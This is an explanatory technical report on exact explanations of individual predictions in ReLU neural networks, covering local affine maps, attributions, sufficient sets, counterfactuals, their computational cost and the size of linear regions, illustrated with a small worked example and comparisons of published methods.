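# Exact explanations of individual predictions in ReLU networks and what they cost to compute

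## What counts as an exact explanation of one prediction?

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns a class without giving reasons. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply those reasons, but most of their methods probe the network from outside and give only approximate explanations. ReLU networks, a long-established family, have a structure simple enough that some questions about a single prediction have exact answers that can be checked mathematically. The computation needed to answer these questions ranges from almost none to more than any computer can perform.

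### The network and a small example

A ReLU network alternates two kinds of step. An affine step multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums the results and adds a constant, as in 3a − 2b + 1, where a and b are the inputs. A ReLU step then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each application of ReLU is a unit, which is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. The final step is affine and produces one score per class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Many networks then convert logits into probabilities, but the conversion keeps their order, so the logits alone determine the predicted class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a score among features, therefore takes the logit as the score to explain.

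The example used from here on has three inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two units, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(x3 − x1). The output is f = 2·h1 − h2 − 0.5, and the class is "yes" when f is above 0 and "no" otherwise. (One score is enough for two classes, since f can stand for the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit.) The input to explain is (1, 0.8, 0.4). For this input, x1 + x2 − 1 = 0.8, so h1 = 0.8, and x3 − x1 = −0.6, so h2 = 0. That gives f = 1.6 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.1, and the class is "yes".

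The activation pattern lists which units are on and which are off, and here it is (on, off). Every input with x1 + x2 above 1 and x3 no larger than x1 has this pattern, and together these inputs form a linear region. Inside it, h1 is x1 + x2 − 1 and h2 is 0, so the network reduces to f = 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2.5. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) showed that in any network with piecewise linear units, the inputs that share a pattern form a convex region with flat sides, on which the classifier is linear. Two units allow four patterns, and all four occur in the example.

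### True of the network, useful to a person

Proving that a statement about a network is true does not show that the statement helps anybody. Chu and colleagues call an interpretation exact when it is mathematically equivalent to the network. By that standard alone, a printout of the weights would count as an exact interpretation. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the SHAP method, Lundberg and Lee (2017) say that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that a deep network cannot be, because nobody can follow it.

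A linear formula can have too many terms for a user to understand. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly, no user will understand why the model made its prediction, even if they can inspect every weight. An explanation that comes with a guarantee can also be too large. For one handwritten digit and a network with roughly 230,000 ReLUs, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) computes a set of pixels that, if left unchanged, guarantees the predicted class even when every other pixel shifts by up to 0.25. The set covers so much of the image that the paper calls it "too large to be meaningful".

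There are formal tests of whether an explanation is true, but none of whether it is useful. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, accept that interpretability is subjective and use succinctness as a proxy. Most work on guaranteed explanations does the same, which is why researchers put so much effort into making sets of features smaller. The proxy is rough, because a set of ten scattered pixels is small but may still tell a reader very little.

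### Five exact answers to "why this output?"

The most direct explanation is the formula the network applies to the input. This formula, the **local affine map**, consists of a matrix A and a constant vector D such that the output equals Ax + D throughout the region containing the input. In the example, A is the single row (2, 2, 0) and D is −2.5, so a small increase in x1 or x2 raises the score by twice that amount, and x3 has no effect within the region. The map depends only on the network and the input, so the person asking has nothing else to choose.

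A slope can miss what produced the score. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the one-input example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but the slope at x = 2 is zero, so x appears to have contributed nothing. They instead compare the input with a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. An attribution divides the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features.

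A **path attribution** moves from the baseline to the input along some path and credits each feature with the change in score that its own movement causes. Integrated gradients, the version that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, uses the straight line:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Each feature's share is its change from the baseline times the average slope of f in that feature along the path. With (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, f starts at −0.5, and the difference to divide is 1.6. On the straight line to (1, 0.8, 0.4), h1 is off for the first 5/9 of the way and on for the remaining 4/9, and h2 is always off. So x1 gets 1 × 2 × 4/9, about 0.89, x2 gets about 0.71, and x3 gets 0. The shares add up to 1.6, as they must for any path. Software usually approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues find 20 to 300 gradient evaluations sufficient. In a ReLU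 network the slope changes only where a unit switches, so the integral of a logit's slope is a finite sum and can be computed exactly, as it is here.

**Shapley values**, which come from the theory of cooperative games, replace the smooth path with jumps. Start at the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the score changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Written over sets of features instead of orders, with n features and v(S) for the score when only the features in S are present, it is

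φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set that leaves out i. With the same baseline as before the example yields 1.0 for x1, 0.8 for x2 and −0.2 for x3. These also add up to 1.6, but x3 has acquired a negative share. In half of the six orders x3 arrives before x1, which switches h2 on and costs 0.4 points; in the other half it changes nothing. The straight line never passes through those mixed inputs.

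So two exact attributions computed from the same baseline differ on whether x3 mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar difference with the function min(x1, x2) and thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. Attributions also depend on how v(S) is defined. An absent feature can take a fixed baseline value, as above, or the score can be averaged over values drawn from data, with or without accounting for dependence between features. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method of this kind is free of assumptions. That seems right, so an attribution is exact only relative to the chosen method and definition of v(S).

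Attributions divide up a number, while the other two kinds of answer concern the predicted class. A **sufficient set** is a set of features that, when fixed at their current values, guarantee the predicted class for all values of the other features in a stated range. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, brought the idea to neural networks from logic, where it is called an abductive explanation. In the example, {x1, x2} is sufficient over the full range from 0 to 1. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.8, h1 stays at 0.8, and h2 stays at 0 because x3 cannot exceed 1, so f is 1.1 for every x3. If x2 can vary too, it can fall to 0, which lowers f to −0.5. The same can happen if x1 varies instead of x2.

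The set of all features is always sufficient, so researchers look for small sufficient sets. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient, and minimum if no other sufficient set has fewer features. A minimal set may not be minimum, because features can substitute for one another. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier for which {x2, x3} is minimal even though x1 alone is sufficient. In the running example, {x1, x2} is both minimal and minimum.

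The range allowed for the free features matters just as much. Early work let them take any value in their domain, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes, while later work often confines them to a small neighbourhood of the input. If each feature in the example can move by at most 0.25, f cannot drop below 0.1, so the empty set is sufficient and no feature needs to be fixed. A very short explanation may therefore be due more to a narrow range than to a simple network.

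Finally, a prediction can be explained with a counterfactual, which is a changed input that the network assigns to a different class. A **nearest counterfactual** is one at the smallest distance from the original input. If distance means the largest change in any one feature, the nearest counterfactual in the example lowers x1 and x2 by 0.275 each, which brings the score to exactly 0 and changes the class to "no". (The earlier range of 0.25 could not change the class because it is smaller than 0.275.) If distance means the number of features changed, lowering x2 alone to 0.25 or less is enough, and changing x1 alone can also work. Infinitely many inputs then tie for nearest, which Ignatiev and colleagues raise as a difficulty for any definition that has to cover all of them.

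A counterfactual explanation is exact if no nearer counterfactual exists. *CONFEX* (2025) guarantees this for ReLU networks with a mixed-integer programming solver, a tool for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. A search that only follows gradients may return a counterfactual that is farther away than necessary, or find none. The algorithm in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) repeatedly halves an interval of distances until it finds the nearest counterfactual to within a tolerance set by the user. It also returns a lower bound on the true distance, so its answer is not quite exact but has a proven margin of error.

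### How LIME and sampled SHAP differ

LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP, two of the most familiar explanation tools, return estimates without such a margin. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving nearby copies more weight. In the example, h1 would be off for copies with a low x1 or x2, so the fitted formula would blend several regions. Using more copies would make the formula more stable, but it still wouldn't become 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2.5. Sampled SHAP estimates the Shapley values, which are precisely defined, but it evaluates only some of the orders or subsets in their definition.

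LIME and SHAP results both depend on which samples are randomly drawn. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, reran both methods with 50 random seeds on a spam classifier with 57 features. The feature rankings correlated at 0.09 for LIME and 0.51 for SHAP, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Fixing the seed makes LIME give the same answer every time, but that answer is still an estimate.

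### Cost, and two verdicts that seem to conflict

One way to measure the computation an explanation needs is to count the arithmetic, with one run of the network on one input as the natural unit. Another is to time it in seconds, which users notice but which depend on the machine and the software. LIME, for example, took Ribeiro and colleagues about ten minutes per image on Inception, a large image classifier of the time. For judging what will happen in a bigger network, the most important thing is how fast the arithmetic or the time grows with the number of features and units. Computing Shapley values straight from the definition requires the score for every subset of features, which takes 8 runs for the three features of the example and 1,048,576 for twenty.

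Two papers from 2026 appear to contradict each other about how much computation exact explanations take. Barua and colleagues conclude that exact explanations of individual samples are within reach "with a reasonable computational effort", while Boumazouza and colleagues write that exact methods "quickly become intractable for realistic networks". De Palma and colleagues likewise find that optimal guaranteed explanations are rarely achievable for modern architectures.

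Barua and colleagues use "exact" to describe the local affine map, which reproduces the score at one input, whereas Boumazouza and colleagues use it to describe a proof procedure that determines whether the class holds for every input in a range. In the example, the map requires only the pattern (on, off), which the forward pass has already computed. Proving that {x1, x2} is sufficient, and that neither can be removed, requires reasoning about inputs on which the network has not been run, some of them in regions with other patterns. Two units allow four patterns, and each additional unit doubles the number that a proof may have to rule out.

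## How is the exact linear formula for one input computed, and what does it cost?

Once the forward pass has fixed the activation pattern, the network only multiplies and adds, so its layers combine into a single formula, the local affine map. Researchers have published this calculation at least three times since 2018, under different names and with different accounts of how much computation it takes.

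### From the weights to the formula

In matrix form, the first layer of the example network has weights W1 with rows (1, 1, 0) for h1 and (−1, 0, 1) for h2, and constants b1 = (−1, 0). The output layer has weights W2 = (2, −1) and constant b2 = −0.5. The calculation for the input (1, 0.8, 0.4) has four steps.

1. Run the network. The two units receive 0.8 and −0.6.
2. Write 1 for each unit that is on and 0 for each that is off. This list, here (1, 0), is the mask. Put it on the diagonal of a matrix S that is zero everywhere else. For this input, multiplying by S does the same job as ReLU: it keeps the 0.8 and wipes out the −0.6.
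3. Multiply the weights with the mask between them, A = W2·S·W1. The product W2·S is (2, 0), so h2 drops out and A is 2·(1, 1, 0) = (2, 2, 0).
4. Send the constants through the same masked weights, D = W2·S·b1 + b2 = −2 − 0.5 = −2.5.

The result is the formula from before, f = 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2.5. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives contributions of 2, 1.6 and 0. Adding these to the constant gives the score of 1.1.

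A deeper network only makes the product longer. With two hidden layers it is

A = W3·S2·W2·S1·W1

D = b3 + W3·S2·b2 + W3·S2·W2·S1·b1

and every further layer adds one mask and one weight matrix to A and one term to D. Chu and colleagues derived a closed form of this kind in 2018 for any activation made of straight pieces; a unit with several pieces needs the slope and intercept of the piece it is on, where ReLU needs only a 1 or a 0. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, proved the masked product for ReLU networks, and Barua and colleagues present it again in 2026.

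When a unit receives exactly 0, Sudjianto and colleagues count it as on, while Barua and colleagues count it as off. Both conventions give the same score. At (1, 0, 0.4), for instance, h1 receives 0, and f is −0.5 whether we use the formula with h1 on, 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2.5, or the formula with h1 off, the constant −0.5. The slopes differ, though, so the explanation at such a point depends on the convention.

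The other case is a layer in which every unit is off. The input (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) switches off both units of the example, so its formula is f = −0.5, with all three slopes at zero. This formula correctly describes the network around this input, but a person can learn almost nothing from it about why the class is "no".

### Each row is a gradient

Each row of A is the gradient of one class's logit with respect to the input, so each entry is the rate at which that logit changes when one feature changes. Every deep-learning library can compute this gradient by backpropagation. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that two familiar ways of explaining image classifiers therefore show quantities from the local affine map. The saliency map, which shows the plain gradient, displays a row of A, and input × gradient displays the contributions.

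Since f(x) = A·x + D, the constant D is the score minus A·x, which is how Lim and colleagues obtain it. So an exact formula for one logit takes a forward pass, a backward pass and a subtraction. The backward pass has to start from the logit, because the gradient of the probability or the training loss is not a row of A.

### Counting the multiplications

Suppose a network has d input features, L hidden layers of h units each, and C classes. A forward pass multiplies by each weight once, so it takes d·h + (L − 1)·h² + h·C multiplications.

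A program can compute the product for A starting from either end. If it starts at the output, it takes the row of output weights for one class and multiplies it by the last mask and the last hidden weight matrix. This gives another single row, and the program continues the same way down to the inputs, as backpropagation does. It uses each weight about once, so one row of A takes about as much computation as a forward pass, and all C rows take about C times as much.

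The program can also start from the input side, by multiplying the two earliest weight matrices together. The running product is then a full matrix with h rows and d columns, and each further hidden layer takes h·h·d multiplications. Both orders give the same A. The table compares the two orders for a network that separates spam from other email using 57 features, and for an invented network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 units and ten classes.

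| Multiplications | 57 inputs, hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4, two classes | 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 1,080 | 2,794,000 |
| One row of A, from the output side | 1,072 | 2,784,000 |
| All rows of A, from the output side | 2,144 | 27,840,000 |
| All rows of A, from the input side | 9,576 | 1,575,840,000 |

In the small network the order hardly matters, because a laptop gets through ten thousand multiplications in microseconds. In the larger one, working from the input side costs more than 500 forward passes. (A program can save some of this by deleting the units that are off. If half the units in each layer are off, a matrix between two hidden layers shrinks to a quarter of its size.)

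Barua and colleagues state that their method takes O(L·h·d) operations, meaning that the number grows no faster than the number of layers (L) times the width (h) times the number of features (d). They include the factor L because each layer needs one mask and one matrix multiplication. This is true whether the multiplication starts from the input side or the output side, but the work in each multiplication depends on the size of both matrices. For a single row from the output side, the stated figure holds as long as no hidden layer is wider than the input, since h² is then at most h·d. With wider layers, even the forward pass outgrows it. In the invented network, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units per layer doubles L·h·d but multiplies the operations in the forward pass by about 3.4. Computing full matrices from the input side takes O(L·h²·d) operations, a factor of h more than the published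 figure. That figure is probably best read as the number of operations needed to explain one logit in a network whose hidden layers are not too wide.

The missing factor appears in the older count by Chu and colleagues, who work from the input side. For each hidden layer, their total includes the product of its width, the next layer's width, and the number of features plus one, where the extra one accounts for the constant term. The additional work produces intermediate matrices that express what each hidden unit receives as a linear formula in the features. The borders of the linear region are where these formulas equal zero. This work is unnecessary for explaining one score without finding the borders. Their summary figure, however, treats the layer widths as constants and grows only with the number of training examples times the number of features.

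The number of passes a method needs doesn't show how much computation each pass takes. *Front-propagation Algorithm* (2024) presents a method that extracts a linear function from a trained network in a single forward pass, and cites as its main advantage that other explanation methods often need several runs. This saves a lot of computation compared with LIME or sampled SHAP, but at most one backward pass compared with the gradient. Whether it saves even that depends on what the forward pass carries along, since carrying a full matrix takes far more computation than carrying one list of numbers.

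### OpenBox does not enumerate every region

OpenBox, the method of Chu and colleagues, starts with the closed form for one fixed input, which for a ReLU network is the masked product above. To describe the network more widely, its algorithm goes through the training examples, records the activation pattern of each, and computes a new map only when it meets a new pattern. In the worst case it computes one map per training example, no matter how many linear regions exist. Chu and colleagues write that in practice "we do not need to compute the entire set", and they suggest adding a map whenever a new input requires one. Barua and colleagues distinguish their work from OpenBox, which they list as a global method that requires a lot of computation due to "full enumeration" of the linear regions, but the procedure in the OpenBox paper requires much less.

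Sudjianto and colleagues do the same. They consider investigating every possible pattern unrealistic and unnecessary, so their Aletheia toolkit covers only the patterns that occur in the training data. However, reusing maps may save very little work. For a credit-scoring dataset and a network with four hidden layers of 40 units, they found 7,423 separate formulas for roughly 7,900 training cases.

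Exact maps for single inputs were thus available well before 2026. Chu and colleagues tested their method, OpenBox, on small networks they trained to tell ankle boots from bags and coats from pullovers, using images of 28 by 28 pixels and hidden layers of 8 and 2 units. OpenBox reproduced the networks' probabilities on every image they tested, as follows from the algebra. LIME's local formulas gave different probabilities, with especially large errors for coats and pullovers, and some of the values fell outside the range from 0 to 1. For about half of the images, OpenBox gave the same explanation for the image and its nearest neighbour in the data.

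The weights that separated coats from pullovers were exact but cluttered, so Chu and colleagues trained further networks whose weights had to be non-negative and sparse (mostly zero). They explained these networks by the same method, but the formulas were easier to read because they highlighted the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover. Accuracy on new images fell only from 0.868 to 0.867.

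The paper also tested the usefulness of the weights on these constrained networks by setting an image's most heavily weighted pixels to zero and measuring how much the prediction changed. Zeroing the pixels chosen by OpenBox always changed the average probability more than zeroing the same number chosen by LIME, and it changed the predicted class of more images. This suggests that the exact weights identify pixels the network relies on, although the networks were tiny and OpenBox was compared only with LIME. The paper gives no timings for OpenBox, but it reports that LIME could not process all the images in 24 hours on a desktop computer, so the comparison used 600 test images for each pair of garments.

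### Re3 and its experiments

Barua and colleagues call their method Re3, for ReLU Region Reasoning. For each sample, it finds the mask, computes A and D, and converts them into contributions to every logit and every probability. It also groups the samples by region and draws how strongly each feature feeds each active unit and how the units feed the output. For one iris flower that a network classified as the species virginica, the petal width acted mainly through three of the eight units in the first layer, which passed their signals on to a single unit in the second. This information about individual units can help developers debug a network, and neither LIME nor SHAP provides it.

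The main experiments use five public tabular datasets. Barua and colleagues trained three networks on each dataset: one with a single hidden layer of 8 units, one with two layers of 8 and 4 units, and one with three layers of 16, 8 and 4 units. All of them classified more than 80% of the test samples correctly. The largest network, the spam classifier in the first column of the table above, has only about a thousand weights.

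The repeatability test mentioned earlier for the spam data was run with 50 random seeds on all five datasets. It used 15 test samples from each dataset and the networks with three hidden layers. The next table gives the correlations between the feature rankings from different runs.

| Dataset | Samples | Features | LIME | SHAP | Re3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris species | 150 | 4 | 0.677 | 0.941 | 1.000 |
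| Phone sensors, standing or walking | 31,991 | 6 | 0.669 | 0.807 | 1.000 |
| Wheat varieties | 210 | 7 | 0.671 | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| Diabetes health survey | 253,680 | 16 | 0.732 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| Spam email | 4,601 | 57 | 0.094 | 0.508 | 1.000 |

The most important feature also never changed with Re3, while on the spam data it changed 648 times with LIME and 419 times with SHAP.

However, Re3 scores perfectly because it has no random step. A program that always ranked the features alphabetically would also score 1.000. The table therefore measures the noise in LIME and SHAP. Barua and colleagues conclude that sampling methods become less reliable as the number of features grows. SHAP's scores fit that conclusion fairly well, but LIME's are flat between 4 and 16 features and drop sharply only on the spam data.

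Re3 reproduced every prediction without error, but this too follows from the algebra, so it mainly shows that the code is correct. The comparison of rankings is harder to interpret. Averaged over the test samples, Re3's ranking for the networks with three hidden layers matched those of LIME and SHAP perfectly on the iris data, but on the spam data the correlation was 0.48 with LIME and 0.79 with SHAP. Barua and colleagues treat agreement with these established methods as support for Re3, but the weaker agreement on the spam data doesn't count against it, because its formulas are just as correct there as on the iris data. LIME and SHAP describe how the network behaves over a wider set of inputs, so their rankings need not match the ranking of the slopes at one point.

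Barua and colleagues used two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), each with 70,000 grey images of 28 by 28 pixels in ten classes. Some of their networks take the 784 pixels directly. Others first use convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, to reduce it to 128 features that an ordinary ReLU network then classifies. For these, they applied Re3 only to the ordinary network and treated the convolutional layers as fixed preprocessing. The formulas are therefore exact in terms of the 128 features, but a reader would still have to find out what those features mean. The results for both kinds of network are counts of linear regions, which are more relevant to how widely a formula applies than to how much computation it takes.

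Barua and colleagues stopped at the 128 features, but a backward pass through the convolutional layers would have given them a formula in terms of the pixels. Lim and colleagues note that convolution and pooling, the step that condenses neighbouring values into one, are both linear for a given input. They apply their own method to VGG-16, a large image classifier, all the way down to the pixels.

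The main text of the Re3 article reports no running times, so its claim of "reasonable computational effort" rests on the O(L·h·d) figure. The claim is still very likely true, since one logit needs only about two passes. Computing the map for one input takes the same amount of computation however many regions the network has, so Barua and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they write that the growing number of regions limits Re3 on very large models. That number does matter for an analysis of all the regions.

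### Leaving out some of the active units

Lim and colleagues accept that the full formula is exact but object that it can blend reasons for a class with reasons against it. In their small example, two units compute x2 − x1 and x1 + x2 − 4, and the score is the first unit's value minus the second's, plus 1. At the input (1, 4), both units are on, with values 3 and 1, and the score is 3. The full formula is −2·x1 + 5. The feature x2 feeds both units but doesn't appear in the formula because its two effects cancel.

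To fix this, they build the formula from a path, a connected subset of the active units. An algorithm works backwards from the output and keeps the units in each layer that most favour the chosen class. In the example, it keeps only the first unit, which gives the formula x2 − x1, so x2 supports the class and x1 opposes it. This formula is easier to interpret, but it no longer equals the network's output.

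Lim and colleagues compared the methods on ten classes of photographs. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty image in order of attributed importance and measures how quickly the network recognises the class, with 1 as the best score. Paths scored 0.936, integrated gradients 0.926, the exact contributions 0.883 and the plain gradient 0.822. The exact contributions also did worse than paths and integrated gradients when pixels were removed instead. Such tests change so much of the image that the input almost certainly leaves its linear region, so there is no particular reason to expect a formula that describes only that region to score best. Still, the results give reason to doubt that the exact formula is the best guide to which parts of an image matter overall.

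### Contributions depend on where zero lies

A feature's slope describes how the score changes when the feature changes. Its contribution, the slope times the feature's value, also depends on where the feature's scale has its zero. Suppose we record the first feature of the running example as u = x1 − 1 and adjust the network's constants so that it computes the same scores. The formula becomes f = 2·u + 2·x2 − 0.5. The slopes are still 2, 2 and 0 and the score is still 1.1, but the first feature now has the value 0, so its contribution falls from 2 to 0 and the formula's constant rises by 2.

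*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows this on handwritten digits with two networks that make identical predictions, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradients are identical, but input × gradient gives a different picture for each. Integrated gradients also differ if the baseline is zero for both, because zero means black for one network and white for the other. They agree if the baseline is a black image for both.

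In the Re3 experiments, Barua and colleagues standardised the continuous features before training, so zero is each of those features' average in the training data. An iris with an exactly average petal width therefore gets a petal-width contribution of 0, however steep the slope. The contributions are exact only relative to this baseline, which is a choice, though it may be a sensible one.

Treating A·x as a comparison with the zero input extends the local formula to a point where it may not hold. In the running example, the formula gives −2.5 at (0, 0, 0), but the network outputs −0.5 there because h1 is off. The contributions therefore add up to 3.6, while the real difference in output, which integrated gradients and Shapley values divide among the inputs, is 1.6.

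The constant of −2.5 belongs to no feature, and it is larger in magnitude than any single contribution. Of this, −2 comes from the constant inside h1, which counts only because x1 and x2 are high enough to switch that unit on. The formula doesn't determine how to divide that −2 between the two features, though one could argue that they should share it. A bar chart of the contributions that omits the constant would be misleading here, because the bars would add up to 3.6 while the score is 1.1.

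Statements about changes don't depend on where the scales have their zeros. For example, if x2 falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the score falls by exactly 0.2.

### Contributions to a probability are approximate

Re3 also reports how much each feature contributes to the predicted probability, and Barua and colleagues describe these numbers as exact. The conversion from logits to probabilities, called softmax, is

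p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_k is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all classes. This function is curved, so no linear formula reproduces it. Re3 multiplies the contributions to the logits by the derivative of softmax at the current input:

∂p_k/∂z_j = p_k·(1 − p_k) if j = k, and −p_k·p_j otherwise

A derivative gives the right rate for a very small change. Contributions are usually not small, so the derivative gives only a first-order approximation of them, which replaces a curve with its tangent.

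The running example shows the size of the error. Let f be the logit for "yes" and let the logit for "no" be 0. At f = 1.1, the probability of "yes" is about 0.75 and its derivative is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Multiplying by this derivative converts the first feature's contribution of 2 to the logit into a contribution of about 0.37 to the probability. But setting x1 to 0 lowers f to −0.9 and the probability to 0.29, a drop of 0.46. The converted contributions also fail to add up to the probability of 0.75, since their sum is 0.21 even with the constant included.

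The error grows when the network is confident. At f = 10 the derivative is about 0.00005, so every feature would appear to contribute almost nothing to a probability of almost 1, however much it adds to the logit. Networks are confident often enough for this to matter. In the OpenBox experiments, the predicted probability was practically 0 or 1 for most of the boots and bags.

Chu and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving softmax outside the formula, so the probabilities are exactly softmax(A·x + D). Another exact option is to explain the odds, the probability of one class divided by that of another. The logarithm of the odds equals the difference between the two logits, which is linear within a region. In the example, lowering x2 by 0.1 multiplies the odds of "yes" by exactly exp(−0.2), or about 0.82, as long as no unit switches on or off along the way.

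## How far from the input does the formula hold?

The local affine map reproduces the network's output until some unit switches on or off. In the running example, suppose x1 falls from 1 to 0.3 while x2 and x3 stay at 0.8 and 0.4. Now x3 is larger than x1, so h2 switches on. The formula 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2.5 gives −0.3, but the network's output is −0.4. The error is small and the class is "no" either way, but someone with only the formula cannot tell that it no longer applies.

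### One inequality per unit

As long as the units in earlier layers keep their states, unit j's value before ReLU is z_j = a_j·x + c_j, where a_j is the gradient of z_j with respect to the network's input x and c_j is a constant. Unit j adds the condition a_j·x + c_j > 0 if it is on and a_j·x + c_j ≤ 0 if it is off. The linear region is the set of inputs that meet every condition, so it is a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides, though it may extend infinitely in some directions. In the example, the conditions are x1 + x2 − 1 > 0 and x3 − x1 ≤ 0.

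Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, compute these conditions with the masked product that gives A, keeping the result at every hidden layer. In a large network with few features, most of the conditions are redundant because their borders never touch the region. Gaines and Bi prove that a region has at most 2d sides on average, where d is the number of features, regardless of the number of units. With 5 features and 300 units, the average region has at most 10 sides, and the other 290 or so conditions don't affect its shape.

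### The distance to the nearest edge

A step δ away from the input changes z_j by a_j·δ. The size of this change is at most ‖a_j‖·‖δ‖, where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. To switch the unit, the change has to cancel z_j, so the step must be at least |z_j| / ‖a_j‖ long. A step of exactly that length, taken straight towards the unit's border, reaches it. The distance from the input to the edge of its region is therefore

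r(x) = min_j |z_j| / ‖a_j‖

where the minimum runs over all hidden units. (A unit whose gradient is zero cannot switch inside the region and drops out.) Redundant conditions do no harm here. The closest border of all has no other border in front of it, so it must be a real side. Nor does it matter that the formulas for deeper units change from region to region, because none of them changes before the first unit switches.

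In the example, the gradients are (1, 1, 0) for h1 and (−1, 0, 1) for h2, and both have length √2, or about 1.414. The distances are 0.8 / 1.414 = 0.566 for h1 and 0.6 / 1.414 = 0.424 for h2. The formula therefore holds for every input less than 0.424 away, and the nearest point on the edge is (0.7, 0.8, 0.7), where x1 and x3 are equal.

This radius covers every direction, including the worst one, so a single feature can often move further on its own. x1 can fall by 0.6 before h2 turns on, x2 can fall by 0.8, and x3 can take any value from 0 to 1. The same gradients give these intervals, with the feature's entry in a_j replacing the length of a_j.

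If distance means the largest change in any one feature, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a_j. This is 2 for both units, so the distances are 0.4 and 0.3. The range of 0.25 and the nearest counterfactual at 0.275, both from the start of the report, lie within 0.3, so the local formula alone is enough to work out both results for this input.

Computing the radius takes more arithmetic than computing the formula, because it requires a gradient for every hidden unit as well as for one logit. A program can compute all of these gradients by working forward from the input. For the invented network with three layers of 1,000 units, this takes the 500-odd forward passes counted earlier. The amount of matrix multiplication is fixed and no search is needed, so an ordinary computer should finish in about a second.

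### A distance that changes when the input space does not

Barua and colleagues also report distances to the nearest border, but they divide |z_j| by the length of the unit's vector of weights from the previous layer. This gives the correct distance for a unit in the first layer, because its inputs are the features themselves. For a deeper unit, it measures how far the previous layer's outputs would have to move, and the same movement could require a large or a small change in the features.

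The difference shows up if the example gains a second-layer unit that receives h1 − 0.3. At (1, 0.8, 0.4) this unit receives 0.5 and its only weight is 1, so the method of Barua and colleagues puts its border at a distance of 0.5. In terms of the features, the unit receives x1 + x2 − 1.3, whose gradient has length 1.414, so the true distance is 0.354. The method would give 0.424, the distance for h2, as the smallest over all three units, and a user who relied on it could leave the region without noticing.

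The calculated distance can be too large or too small, and the error can change even when the network's behaviour doesn't. If we multiply the weights and constant of h1 by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, every output and region stays the same. But the second-layer unit now has a weight of 0.1, and the calculated distance to its border rises from 0.5 to 5.

Of the published distances for the iris networks, only those for the network with one hidden layer are certain to be distances between inputs. The median over the test flowers is 0.145 with two hidden layers and 0.109 with three. The features are standardised, so 0.109 would be about a tenth of a standard deviation if it were measured between inputs. The distances imply that 8 of the 30 test flowers are sure to stay in their region after a step of 0.5 with one hidden layer, 7 with two and 2 with three. Barua and colleagues conclude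 that deeper networks have smaller regions. That is plausible, but their three-layer network also has 28 units against 8 in the shallowest, and more units mean more borders at any depth.

### Few regions contain data, many more exist

How many regions a network has depends on which ones count. Charisopoulos and Maragos (2018), in *A Tropical Approach to Neural Networks with Piecewise Linear Activations*, give the maximum for a single layer of m units with n inputs as the smaller of 2^m and

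C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m. Gaines and Bi point out that a one-layer network always reaches this number unless its weights are degenerate, for instance because two borders are exactly parallel. An iris network with 4 features and 8 units therefore has 163 regions, out of 256 conceivable patterns.

Barua and colleagues report 12 regions for that network. Their counts match the number of regions that contain at least one training sample, so they leave out empty regions. The next table compares their counts with the total from the formula, which applies only to the networks with one hidden layer.

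| Dataset | Features | All regions, one layer of 8 | With training data, one layer of 8 | With training data, layers of 8 and 4 | With training data, layers of 16, 8 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris species | 4 | 163 | 12 | 17 | 35 |
| Phone sensors | 6 | 247 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 |
| Wheat varieties | 7 | 255 | 26 | 33 | 52 |
| Diabetes survey | 16 | 256 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 |
| Spam email | 57 | 256 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 |

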